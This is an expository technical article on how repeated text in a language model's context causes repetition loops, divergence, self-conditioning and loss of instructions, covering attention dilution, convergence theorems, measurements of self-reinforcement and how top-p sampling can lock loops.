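# How contexts filled with repeated content destabilize language model outputs

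## Repeated text in a model's context: terms and kinds of failure

A large language model is a program that predicts text by computing a probability for every possible next piece. A computer uses these predictions to write new text, picking one piece at a time. Chat assistants, coding tools and the "agents" that carry out long tasks with little supervision all work this way. Their output therefore depends on the preceding text, and in a long session much of that text can be copies of one word, sentence or server message. These copies can cause the model to produce the same text without end, switch abruptly to something unrelated, repeat its own old mistakes, or act as if an instruction from the start of the session were no longer there.

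### How a model produces text

A token is a piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

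Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program running the model picks one of them, say "all", adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model therefore processes a word it has just produced in the same way as a word that a person typed. The process stops when the model produces a special end marker or the program reaches a length limit.

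During training, the network always predicts the next token from the true text, even where it would have chosen different tokens, but in use it continues from its own earlier choices. One poor choice can lead to a kind of text that was rare in training, and every later prediction then builds on that text.

A model's context is the text it can read when it makes a prediction, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its documentation for the Claude models, lists a window of one million tokens for the recent models and 200,000 for the others. A turn is one message from the user, the model or a tool (a program the model can call, such as a search engine or a command line), and every turn uses some of the window's tokens. Earlier turns stay in the context in full, so each response becomes part of the input for the next.

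The harness, the program that surrounds the model and runs its tool calls, controls what goes into the context window. It may pass on every turn unchanged, delete some turns, or replace the older part of the transcript with a shorter summary (compaction).

### Attention and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network in which attention lets the prediction at one position draw on earlier positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the transformer chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the steps. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It divides each of these scores by the square root of the key's length, and a softmax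 turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, has this in one line:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. An attention head is a unit that does this calculation. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and a model has a stack of roughly a dozen to a hundred layers.

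Because the weights sum to one, tokens compete for them, and copies compete as a group. Suppose that one head gives an important token the score *s* and each of *n* identical tokens the score *t*. If no other token matters, the important one receives the weight

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n\,e^{t}}$$

If an important token and 300 copies of another token all have equal attention scores, the important token receives 1/301 of the attention weight. To receive as much weight as all the copies together, its score must be higher than theirs by ln 300, or about 5.7. The average of 300 identical values is also the same as the average of 30, so a head that attends only to the copies outputs their content but not their number. Both results are idealised. Information about position makes the copies slightly different from one another, and a trained head may well produce a gap of 5.7 where the task requires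 it.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the context, that receives a lot of attention even though it carries little information. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it.

Each token also has a residual stream, a list of numbers to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a channel through which the layers communicate. Attention heads move information from one token's stream into another's. The model computes the logits from the last token's stream after the final layer.

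### Samplers

The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate rule, the sampler, picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. It is deterministic, so the same model with the same context produces the same text. Jurafsky and Martin describe text generated this way as generic and often quite repetitive.

Most systems adjust the probabilities and then sample from them. One way to adjust them is temperature, which divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax. In the textbook's four-word example, a τ of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a τ of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. A τ of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

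Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, cuts off the improbable end of the list. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, define the candidates as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*:

$$\sum_{x\in V^{(p)}}P(x\mid x_{1:i-1})\ \ge\ p$$

Every token outside the set gets probability zero, and the remaining probabilities increase proportionally so that they sum to one. With *p* at 0.9 and the original probabilities, the set contains "all", "the" and "your", which have a combined probability of 0.92, and excludes "that". The older top-k rule keeps a fixed number of candidates, however the probability is spread among them.

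The size of the top-p set depends on the prediction, and the set can shrink to a single token. If a program first applies a temperature of 0.1 and then a *p* of 0.9, "all" reaches the threshold alone and every other token is removed. When this happens to the next token of a loop, the result is a lock: only the token that continues the loop is left, so the loop cannot end there. Without the cut-off, a loop whose every token had a probability of 0.99 would have a one per cent chance of ending at each step, and only about one such loop in twenty would last for 300 tokens. With the cut-off at 0.9, it cannot end while the probabilities stay that high. Greedy decoding locks at lower probabilities, since the loop's token only has to be more probable than the second-best. A phrase might reach such a point through self-reinforcement, the rise in its probability with each copy already in the context.

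### What repeats, and who put it there

The loop unit is the stretch of text that repeats. It ranges from a single token to a whole exchange between a model and a tool.

| Loop unit | Invented example |
|---|---|
| One token | "no no no no no" |
| A sentence | "The Danube flows through Vienna.", forty times in one answer |
| A turn | The user message "continue", fifty times in one conversation |
| An action and its result | A command that runs a test, followed by the same error report with a new time stamp |
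| Whitespace padding | 2,000 spaces after the last entry of a table |

Repeated pairs of actions and results are seldom exact copies, because a timestamp or request number changes. A harness that searches for exact duplicates will miss them. Repeated whitespace is also easy to overlook because it is invisible on screen.

Repeated text can come from the user, who might paste in a log file with thousands of similar lines, or from a tool that returns the same reply to every call. It can also come from the harness, which may add the same reminder to each turn. Even a harness that removes old material may add repetition. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a procedure that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text, so a long run can collect a series of placeholders. The model can also produce the copies itself. Only in this last case does the repetition reinforce itself, because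 each copy the model writes becomes input for the next. A tool's identical replies don't depend on what the model writes, except that the model could stop calling the tool.

It can be hard to tell whether a loop comes from the model or from the way it is run. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, lists several causes of loops that have little to do with the network's predictions. The generating code may append a complete response a second time when it should add one token, or it may miss the end marker. If a conversation format lacks the right markers between turns, the model may write both sides of the conversation indefinitely. Raschka therefore suggests checking the code, the format and the stopping rule first, then the sampler settings, and the training data last. Any report of a looping model may describe one of these faults if its author has not ruled them out.

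### Five failures

The most familiar failure is the repetition loop, in which the model produces the same loop unit again and again and does not stop by itself. For example, a user asks for a list of ten European rivers. At the sixth entry, the model writes "The Danube flows through Vienna" and repeats that sentence until the program reaches its limit.

In repeated-token divergence, a model asked to repeat a word stops repeating it and writes something else. For example, a user asks for the word "lamp" over and over, and after several hundred copies the model switches to part of a soup recipe. This is puzzling next to the first failure, because copying the last word once more would seem to be the easiest prediction.

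Repeated text in the context can also change a model's answer without making the output repetitive. Suppose a museum's official notice says it closes at six, forty visitor comments say it closes at four, and the model answers four. Comments from forty people who had each gone to the museum would be decent evidence, but forty copies of one comment should count as one. In many-shot steering, people use this effect on purpose by filling the context with examples of the behaviour they want. These examples usually differ in content and share only a pattern.

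A model may make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors, which is called self-conditioning. For example, an agent converting a price list from dollars to euros misplaces the decimal point in three early rows, then gets more of the later rows wrong than it would have if the early ones had been right. Identifying self-conditioning requires this comparison, because a task that is too hard will produce errors early and late even if the early ones don't affect the later ones.

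The last failure is the loss of a stored value or target. For example, a warehouse agent is told to reorder a part when fewer than 12 are left, but it reorders at 20 after reading two hundred nearly identical stock reports, even though the original instruction is still in its context. This failure is hard to separate from context rot, which is the loss of reliability as the input grows while the task stays the same. Context rot can occur even when the added text contains no repetition.

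### An agent that polls a server

Repeated text can quickly make up most of a transcript. In an invented example, an agent has to install a new version of a website. It must check job 5521 once a minute until the status is "ready" and then restart the service on port 8443. If the job is not ready after 400 checks, the agent should stop and notify the operator. The general instructions and tool descriptions take up 3,000 tokens, and the task itself takes up 200. Each check adds about 100 tokens for the agent's call and a reply with the status "pending".

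The calls and replies make up half of the context after 32 checks, three quarters after 100, and about nine tenths after 300, or 30,000 tokens out of 33,200. The whole context still fills only a little over three per cent of a one-million-token window, so a harness that compacts only when the window is nearly full would not have compacted it.

While the job is pending, the agent is right to repeat its last action, so nobody can tell from the transcript whether the model is following its instructions or continuing a pattern. The difference becomes visible only at check 301, when the reply is "ready". A model continuing the pattern would check again. A model might also write something unrelated, report that the job is still pending because 300 earlier replies outweigh the latest one, or restart the service on the wrong port. A copied error could have started much earlier. If the first call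 had asked about job 5512 by mistake, every later call might have repeated the wrong number, and "ready" might never have come. The limit of 400 checks is also hard to follow, because the number of checks so far isn't written down anywhere unless the harness adds it.

If the agent fails at check 301, the cause could be the repetition or the length of the context, which is now ten times as long as at the start. A fair test would compare this context with one that has 30,000 tokens of varied text in place of the 300 checks. Replacing the checks with the line "300 checks, all pending" would probably help the agent, but it would both remove the repetition and shorten the context, so an improvement would not show which one had caused the failure.

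### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical results describe what must happen as copies accumulate, based on the attention formula or a simplified model of text. They hold without exception when their assumptions are met. But those assumptions may include an unlimited number of copies, so the results may not describe a context with only 300.

Measurements of token probabilities are closer to practice. Researchers add copies of a text one at a time and record how the probability of the next copy changes, which reveals self-reinforcement even when the sampler picks something else. These measurements do not show which part of the network is involved, so other researchers examine attention weights and residual streams while a model repeats itself. The more informative studies also switch a component off, because a head's activity during a loop may be a by-product of the loop. If the loop ends when the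 head is off, the head is part of the cause, at least in the model under study.

Other experiments edit the context and leave the network unchanged. They insert a false claim forty times, or replace an agent's correct past actions with wrong ones, and compare the output with what the model produces from the unedited context. If nothing else differs, the edit caused the change in behaviour, whatever the mechanism inside the network. Long-context tests keep the question fixed and vary the text around it. They can separate the effect of repetition from that of length only if they include varied filler of the same length as the repeated filler.

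Records of agent runs come closest to the polling case because they involve real tools and real tasks. They are also the hardest to interpret, because a run that went wrong after 300 duplicate turns also had a long context, and perhaps a difficult task or a faulty harness. Usually nobody ran the same task without the duplicates.

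## Mathematical results on unlimited repetition

As copies accumulate, an instruction receives a smaller share of a head's attention. Suppose that a context holds 200 instruction tokens and *n* copies of another token, and that a simplified head gives each instruction token a score 2 higher than each copy. Each instruction token then counts e², or about 7.4, times as much as a copy. Together the instructions receive this share of the attention:

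$$\frac{200e^{2}}{200e^{2}+n}$$

The share is about 60 per cent at *n* = 1,000, 13 per cent at 10,000 and 1.5 per cent at 100,000. This decline is called dilution. The agent that polls a server also had a 200-token task description, which would receive less than 5 per cent of this head's attention after 300 checks, or 30,000 tokens. A trained head may give the instructions a larger lead than 2, and a model has many heads, so these percentages don't predict when an agent will stop following its instructions.

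No head can increase its top-scoring token's lead forever, though. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2024) proved that softmax must spread its weights over a growing number of items if the scores stay within fixed bounds. If δ is the largest gap between two scores, a single token among *n* can receive at most e^δ/*n* of the attention. A transformer with a finite vocabulary keeps scores within such bounds in every layer, so dilution eventually affects every head that reads the whole context.

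This result comes from length rather than repetition. A novel of 100,000 tokens would dilute the instructions as much as 100,000 copies of one word, if its tokens had the same scores. But the novel's tokens have many different values, which may partly cancel out in the head's weighted average. With copies, all the weight that the instructions lose goes to the same content, so it is possible to work out where the output ends up.

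### One token repeated without end

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about a fixed prefix of *k* tokens followed by *n* copies of a single token. As *n* grows, the representation of the last copy (its residual stream after the final layer) approaches that of the same token with no prefix or other copies.

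For one layer the proof is short. A token that stands alone can attend only to itself, so the head's output is the token's own value. The last of *n* copies attends to the prefix and to all the copies, but the copies share one value, because the model's information about position affects only queries and keys. The output therefore equals that value except for the prefix's contribution, and the prefix receives at most *k*e^δ/*n* of the attention. If *r* is the length of the longest value vector, the two outputs differ by at most

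$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Doubling the number of copies halves this bound. For a network with more layers, the proof relies on the assumption that a small change in a layer's input causes at most a proportional change in its output, so a difference that shrinks to zero in one layer also does so in the next. This part of the proof leaves out the fact that a later layer also takes input from the early copies, whose representations are still far from the limit. The conclusion still holds, because the early copies make up a smaller and smaller share of the text as more copies are added.

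The bound guarantees little for short texts. With invented values of 20 for *k* and 5 for δ, it takes about 3,000 copies to drop below 2*r*, which the difference can never exceed anyway, and about 600,000 to reach one per cent of *r*. Real networks can converge much sooner. Yona and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 a short prefix followed by 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla", and compared the first attention layer's output with its output for the word alone. The difference shrank clearly within that range. The test covers only that layer, but they use it to explain repeated-token divergence, since a late copy comes to resemble a first token and can become an attention sink.

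An earlier paper by Barbero, Banino and colleagues, *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. It proved that the two final representations become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the model may be unable to distinguish the two sequences once they are long enough. This matters for counting, because an agent that has to stop after 400 identical replies must distinguish 399 replies from 400.

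The theorem on counting applies to softmax attention only under certain conditions. It requires the influence of position to fade with distance, and Barbero and colleagues themselves give an alternating pattern of scores for which the attention weights do not converge. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives a counterexample that replaces softmax with α-entmax, a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. The extra copy remains detectable in that example, so a different design could avoid the collapse.

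### A question followed by copies of a sentence

Most repeated text is longer than one token, and other text usually follows it. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about inputs that consist of a query, *N* copies of a block of any length, and a suffix. In one of their prompts, the query asks how many months a United States senator served before he died, the block is the sentence "'Five' is true", and the suffix is "Answer:". As *N* grows, the representation of each suffix token approaches a finite limit in every layer. The model predicts its answer from the last suffix token, so the probabilities of all possible answers also approach limits.

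The proof has five steps:

1. The model encodes order with rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. The score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them. It rises and falls with distance as a sum of finitely many waves, and never leaves fixed bounds.
2. In the first layer, all copies of the block have the same keys and values. As the number of copies grows, the ups and downs of each wave average out, or leave a constant if the wave's period fits the length of the block. The numerator and the denominator of the attention formula, each divided by the length of the text, therefore settle, and so does the head's output.
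3. The suffix token itself is the same for every *N*. The first layer adds the outputs of its heads to this token's vector and passes the result through a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately. Since everything that goes in settles, the layer's output settles too.
4. After the first layer the copies are no longer identical, because the tenth copy has nine predecessors and the thousandth has 999. Late copies are nearly identical, however. For any tolerance, however small, there is a point after which all copies agree to within it.
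5. In the next layer, the authors replace the late copies with exact copies of one of them, and show that the resulting error is as small as they like. The early copies are limited in number, so their share of the attention goes to zero. The averaging argument then works again, and the authors repeat it for every layer up to the last.

The fourth and fifth steps supply what the shorter proof for a single token leaves out.

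The theorem assumes an infinite context window, activations that stay within fixed bounds, and rotary embedding as the only source of information about position. It also assumes that small changes in the input to the normalisation and feed-forward blocks produce proportionally small changes in their output. Bounded activations are a mild assumption, but the infinite window is a stronger one, because the theorem gives no estimate of how many copies it takes to get close to the limit. Some waves are very slow. One that advances by 0.0001 radians per token completes only about a sixth of a cycle over 1,000 copies of a ten-token sentence, so its ups and downs have hardly begun to average out.

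The proof by Hu and colleagues implies that the limit depends only on the repeated block and the token from which the model predicts, although they call it "query-dependent". The weight of everything outside the copies, including the query and the other suffix tokens, goes to zero. Two different questions, each followed by endless copies of "'Five' is true" and the same cue, would therefore give the same probabilities for the next word. In the polling example, the word "ready" would also lose its influence if it stood a few tokens before the end. A model that has read 300 status reports is far from this limit, since an attention head can easily give one new word enough weight to stand out among them.

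### Why some answers never change

The effect of repetition on an answer is measured as the logit of the repeated answer minus the logit of the model's original answer. The original answer has the higher logit while this difference is negative.

Suppose that the gap starts at −4. If every copy counted as new evidence and added 0.1, the repeated answer would catch up with the original after 40 copies, and enough copies would change any answer. That would be reasonable for independent witnesses, and many different examples can have a similar cumulative effect. With exact copies, the gap approaches a limit instead. The answer eventually changes if the limit is +1, but if the limit is −1.5, the original answer stays ahead in the long run. The gap need not move steadily towards its limit, so an answer could change after 50 copies and change back after 500.

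Hu and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,769 multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA and on open questions, 370 from Mintaka and 191 from SimpleQA. After each question they added a sentence asserting one particular answer and repeated it up to 1,000 times. Some answers changed almost at once, some only after many copies, and some never. These are all the patterns that the theorem allows.

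They also measured how many layers had stopped changing at 1,000 copies. A layer counted as converged if its remaining variation was small compared with the total shift caused by the repetition. With a tolerance of 0.1, between 87 and 100 per cent of layers met this criterion, depending on the model and question set. The table gives the percentages for the strictest tolerance, 0.01, rounded to whole numbers, with attention before the slash and feed-forward blocks after it.

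| Model | OpenBookQA | Mintaka | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 82 / 81 | 79 / 81 | 85 / 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 79 / 91 | 66 / 69 | 73 / 73 |
| Apollo-1-4B | 80 / 79 | 87 / 91 | 93 / 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84 / 84 | 87 / 90 | 93 / 94 |
| Falcon3-3B | 87 / 88 | 93 / 94 | 95 / 94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 / 34 | 74 / 69 | 76 / 69 |

Most layers had nearly settled, but in the smallest model more than half were still changing on OpenBookQA. This is consistent with the theorem, which puts no limit on how long settling can take.

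The output showed a similar pattern. As the number of copies increased, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities at different numbers of copies levelled off. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A plateau at 1,000 copies fits the theorem, but it need not be the final one, because the question still has some influence at that length and would lose it in the limit of unlimited copies.

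The sign of the gap's limit, estimated from the network's internal state, was then used to predict which answers would change. At 1,000 copies, the average accuracy over the six models was 86 per cent for changes from one wrong answer to another, 80 per cent for right to wrong and 82 per cent for wrong to right.

These figures are weaker evidence about unlimited repetition than they appear. The estimate for 1,000 copies uses the internal state from a run with 1,000 copies, and the authors check it against the model's answer at the same length. This check mainly tests whether their averaging method reproduces what the network has already computed. An estimate of the limit should fit better as the number of copies grows, but for the two largest models it fits worse. Between 500 and 1,000 copies, the estimate's accuracy on changes from wrong to right fell from 86 to 75 per cent for Falcon3-7B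 and from 83 to 75 per cent for Mistral-7B.

### When the model writes the copies itself

The model's prediction may settle on a wrong answer or on continuing a loop. The fourth and fifth steps of the proof also apply to the last token of the newest copy, so the probability that the model starts another copy settles too. If it settles at 0.99, and the other tokens of the block are equally predictable, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 always picks the repeating token, and the loop never ends.

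However, the theorem covers a single prediction from a fixed input, while a looping model keeps adding to its own input. Neither kind of theorem quite covers the polling agent, because the model writes the calls in its input and the server supplies the replies.

In a small experiment in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models* (2024), a one-layer model with random weights started from a single token and generated 500 more. Its output became less varied until it repeated a single token, because tokens that were already frequent became more likely to appear again.

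Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers*, analysed this feedback mathematically. Their simplest model has two tokens and one head that attends equally to everything written so far. If *p* is the share of token 1 in the text, the probability that the next token is token 1 is

$$q(p)=\tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{a}{\tau}(2p-1)\right)\right)$$

The constant *a* determines how strongly the model favours the more frequent token, and τ is the temperature. With *a* = 2 and τ = 1, if token 1 makes up 60 per cent of the text, its probability of being picked next is 69 per cent. Its share therefore tends to rise until it reaches about 98 per cent, where the share and the probability are equal. Token 2 can come to dominate in the same way, and the prompt and the first few random picks affect which token does. If the temperature is raised to 4, a share of 60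 per cent gives a probability of only 55 per cent, and the text drifts back to an even mix.

With three tokens, each token's share of the text may never settle. In one model, each token becomes less likely the more often the next one in a cycle has appeared, much as in rock-paper-scissors. The shares could settle only at an even mix, but that mix is unstable, and they circle around it forever. The circling slows as the text grows because each new token changes the shares less.

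Blumer and colleagues proved that larger transformers, including those with many layers and rotary embedding, each have a temperature above which the model's long-run statistics settle at a single limit, whatever the prompt. No single temperature works for all transformers, since multiplying a model's output weights by a constant raises the temperature it needs by the same factor. The result has limited use for stopping loops. Blumer and colleagues did not calculate the threshold for any real model, and in their one-layer model very high temperatures make all tokens equally likely, so the loop ends but the output is gibberish. The proof also requires every token to keep some probability at every step, a condition that rules out locks and that greedy decoding and top-p sampling violate.

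Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, offer a more direct explanation of loops. They treat the text as a stream of vectors with stable statistics and a symmetrical, bell-like distribution. Under these assumptions, an attention head's output comes to depend on the current token and the overall statistics of the text, not on which particular tokens came before. After all the layers, the prediction depends on the current token alone, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* tokens. Greedy decoding would then have to loop, because some token in the finite vocabulary must eventually recur, and everything after it would repeat.

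The assumptions are hard to reconcile with an actual loop. A model that starts repeating itself changes the statistics of its own text. Xu and Fang assume those statistics stay constant, though Blumer and colleagues do not. A model that predicts from the current token alone also can't produce many ordinary loops. For example, if greedy decoding repeats the sentence "He looked at the door and at the window" without end, "the" must lead to "door" the first time and to "window" the second, so the model must be using more of the earlier text than the last word.

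## Measurements of how repeated text makes itself more likely

The theorems imply that the probability of another copy approaches a limit, but they do not give the limit for any trained model or the number of copies needed to get near it. Researchers can measure both by recording the probability of the next copy as copies accumulate.

### The first measurements

Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced top-p sampling, studied why a good language model writes badly when a program always picks the most probable text. They had GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several samplers, and counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in at least three copies of the same phrase. With greedy decoding, 74 per cent of passages were repetitive, compared with 0.36 per cent for top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 and 0.28 per cent for human texts.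 Lowering the temperature to 0.7 made repetition more common, raising the share from 0.8 to 8.9 per cent when the sampler chose among the 40 most probable tokens.

They also fed the model repeated phrases and found that a phrase became more probable with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, including randomly sampled ones.

In 2022, Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. Then they took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and repeated each 100 times.

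Over 90 per cent of tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. With further copies, the average probability rose almost steadily until it reached a ceiling. Sentences that were more probable to begin with rose faster and reached a higher ceiling than random words. This helps to explain why greedy decoding loops so often, since it produces highly probable sentences, which reinforce themselves most.

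People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row; only about 0.02 per cent of the sentences in the Wikipedia collection repeat the one before. Even so, *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) attributes repetitive output to training data, because the rate of repetition in the training text correlated strongly with the rate in the output across five datasets. This explanation is compatible with self-reinforcement, since the data could create a tendency to repeat that each new copy then amplifies.

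Xu and colleagues also trained a model to counter the effect, using texts filled with copies of one sentence and a target of giving each token half the probability it had in the previous copy. With greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences in the output fell from 14.5 to 2.9 per cent, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. In a repeat of the 100-copy test, the probabilities fell with each copy. Self-reinforcement is therefore learned, and training can reverse it, at least in a small model and over 100 copies.

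### Two hundred copies in eleven models

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the measurement to newer models and examined why a loop continues once it has started. Chen and Wang tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and DeepSeek families. They took 150 English sentences, 150 Chinese sentences and 22 handwritten items, such as lines of dialogue and code, and wrote out each one up to 200 times. They then ran the model once over the finished text to get the probability of every token in every copy. This method let them study loops without waiting for a model to fall into one by itself.

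Probabilities close to 1 are hard to compare, so Chen and Wang report log-odds. If the loop's next token has probability *q*, its log-odds are

$$\mathrm{logit}(q)=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 per cent, 2.2 to 90 per cent, 4.6 to 99 per cent and 6.9 to 99.9 per cent. The median log-odds rose steeply over the first few copies and then, in most models, kept rising slowly. Three of the curves dipped slightly after 60 to 110 copies. At 200 copies, the medians ranged from 6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 18 for Gemma-2-9B. The chance that a typical token departs from the loop is about 1 in 400 at log-odds of 6 and about 1 in 66 million at 18. Studies of network internals usually attribute the copying to induction heads.

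These curves come from an artificial setup. The copies are exact, no instructions or conversation come before them, and the largest model has 9 billion parameters. The curves don't show how the result would change with a task description before the copies, small differences between the copies, or a much larger model.

### The chance that a loop survives

As long as a model stays in a loop, its context is completely predictable: the opening text, *n* copies of the unit, and the part of the next copy written so far. The sampler therefore has a fixed probability of continuing the loop at each token. Multiplying these probabilities over the tokens of the unit gives *Qₙ*, the probability of completing one more copy after *n* copies. The probability that a loop with *k* copies goes on for at least *m* more is then

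$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies})=Q_k\,Q_{k+1}\cdots Q_{k+m-1}$$

If *Q* stays at 0.99, a loop has a 37 per cent chance of lasting another 100 copies (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 0.9995, the chance is 95 per cent. On average, the loop continues for 99 more copies in the first case and 1,999 in the second, so a small difference in *Q* can determine whether a loop ends soon or runs until it reaches the output limit. *Q* also depends on the length of the repeated unit. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9995, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.99.

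Chen and Wang checked the formula against a real sampler. About 78.9 per cent of the sampled loops survived, and the formula gave 78.6 per cent.

After 200 copies, the median chance of leaving the loop during one copy was about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B and 1 in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B. If these values stayed constant, a loop in the Llama model would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting another 100 copies, while a loop in the Qwen model would have a 98 per cent chance. Both models show self-reinforcement, but under plain sampling only the Qwen model would be likely to stay in the loop.

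A loop can also continue forever even if its probability of continuing never reaches 1, as long as that probability approaches 1 quickly enough. If the chance of leaving is 1/*n* at the *n*th copy, starting with the second, the loop will eventually end. If the chance is 1/*n*² instead, the loop has a 50 per cent chance of never ending. Any fixed ceiling on *Q* below 1, such as 0.9995, guarantees that the loop will eventually end.

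### How top-p removes the exit

Top-p sampling can raise the probability that a loop continues at the next token to exactly 1. It keeps a token only if the probabilities of all more likely tokens sum to less than the threshold *p*. If *p* is above one half, the loop's next token is the only one kept exactly when its original probability *q* is at least *p*.

Suppose first that *q* is at least *p*. The other tokens have a combined probability of 1 − *q*, which is less than *q*, so each of them ranks below the loop's token. The tokens ranked above any one of them therefore have a combined probability of at least *q*. Since *q* is at least *p*, the rule removes every token except the loop's.

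If *q* is less than *p*, the model can still sample a token that leaves the loop. When the loop's token is the most probable, the runner-up remains available because the total probability ranked above it is only *q*. When another token is the most probable, that token remains available because nothing ranks above it.

With a truncation threshold of 0.9, if the token that continues the loop has a probability of exactly 0.9, truncation removes every other token and the chance of leaving the loop falls from 10 per cent to zero. Truncation also lowers this chance when the token's probability is just below the threshold. If the token has a probability of 0.85 and the runner-up 0.08, truncation keeps only these two, and the chance of leaving drops from 15 to 8.6 per cent.

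A copy is locked only if every token in it is locked. In the forced tests, half of the sentences met this condition after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. Chen and Wang then computed the share of 150 units per model that were locked throughout the last ten copies. It was between 71 and 100 per cent with top-p at 0.9, and zero with pure sampling, which removes no tokens. Pure sampling gives zero because the softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, so this result does not mean that leaving the repetition is easy. The smallest chance of leaving at any one token was about 1 in 5 trillion.

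Temperature can make locks more common in programs that apply it before truncating. A temperature of 0.7, for example, lowers the probability needed for a lock from 0.9 to about 0.82. In programs that truncate first, as llama.cpp (a popular program for running open models) does by default, temperature has no effect on locks, because raising it cannot bring back a token that has already been removed.

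### Loops that reach the limit without a lock

Chen and Wang also let models write freely, with a limit of 3,000 new tokens. Their 24 structured prompts asked for lists, tables, logs, dialogue or JSON, a data format built from labels, quotation marks and brackets. Each model answered every prompt 15 times, giving 360 texts per setting. The table shows how many looped until they reached the limit.

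| Sampler | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings (temperature 0.6, with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

Removing truncation makes locks impossible, but most of the endless loops remained. Raising the temperature to 1 prevented many more. Locks are therefore enough to cause endless loops, but they were not the main cause in these runs. Within 3,000 tokens, a near-zero chance of leaving a loop has nearly the same effect as a lock.

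Using a temperature of 1 as a remedy can make a model's texts less complete. Llama-3.1-8B produced at least 90 per cent of the requested items in 23 per cent of its texts at that setting, down from 53 per cent at the recommended temperature. Qwen3-4B improved slightly, from 15 to 21 per cent.

Loops were also more common in structured text than in prose. With recommended settings, 21 per cent of Qwen3-4B's structured texts contained a loop and none of its prose did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 16 per cent for structured texts and 7 per cent for prose.

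### Entering a loop and staying in it

A forced test starts the model inside a loop, so it cannot show how often the model would enter one on its own. The causes of entering a loop may differ from the causes of staying in one, and reasoning models seem to have some additional causes of entry. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the two stages separately in models that have been pruned, meaning that parts of the trained network were removed to reduce the computation it needs. When continuing Wikipedia passages, an unpruned Llama model produced repetitive text 5.9 per cent of the time with top-p at 0.9, and 26.6 per cent with greedy decoding. After pruning and some retraining, the rates rose to 12 to 15 per cent with top-p and about 63 per cent with greedy decoding.

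To study how loops begin, they found where the loop started in each repetitive text from the complete model. They replaced the first two tokens at that point, choosing from the model's two most probable candidates, and let the model continue. The rate of repetition fell from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent with top-p and from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent with greedy decoding. Most of these loops thus depended on a near-even choice where they began. This method cannot be used during generation, because the start of a loop is recognisable only after the text has repeated.

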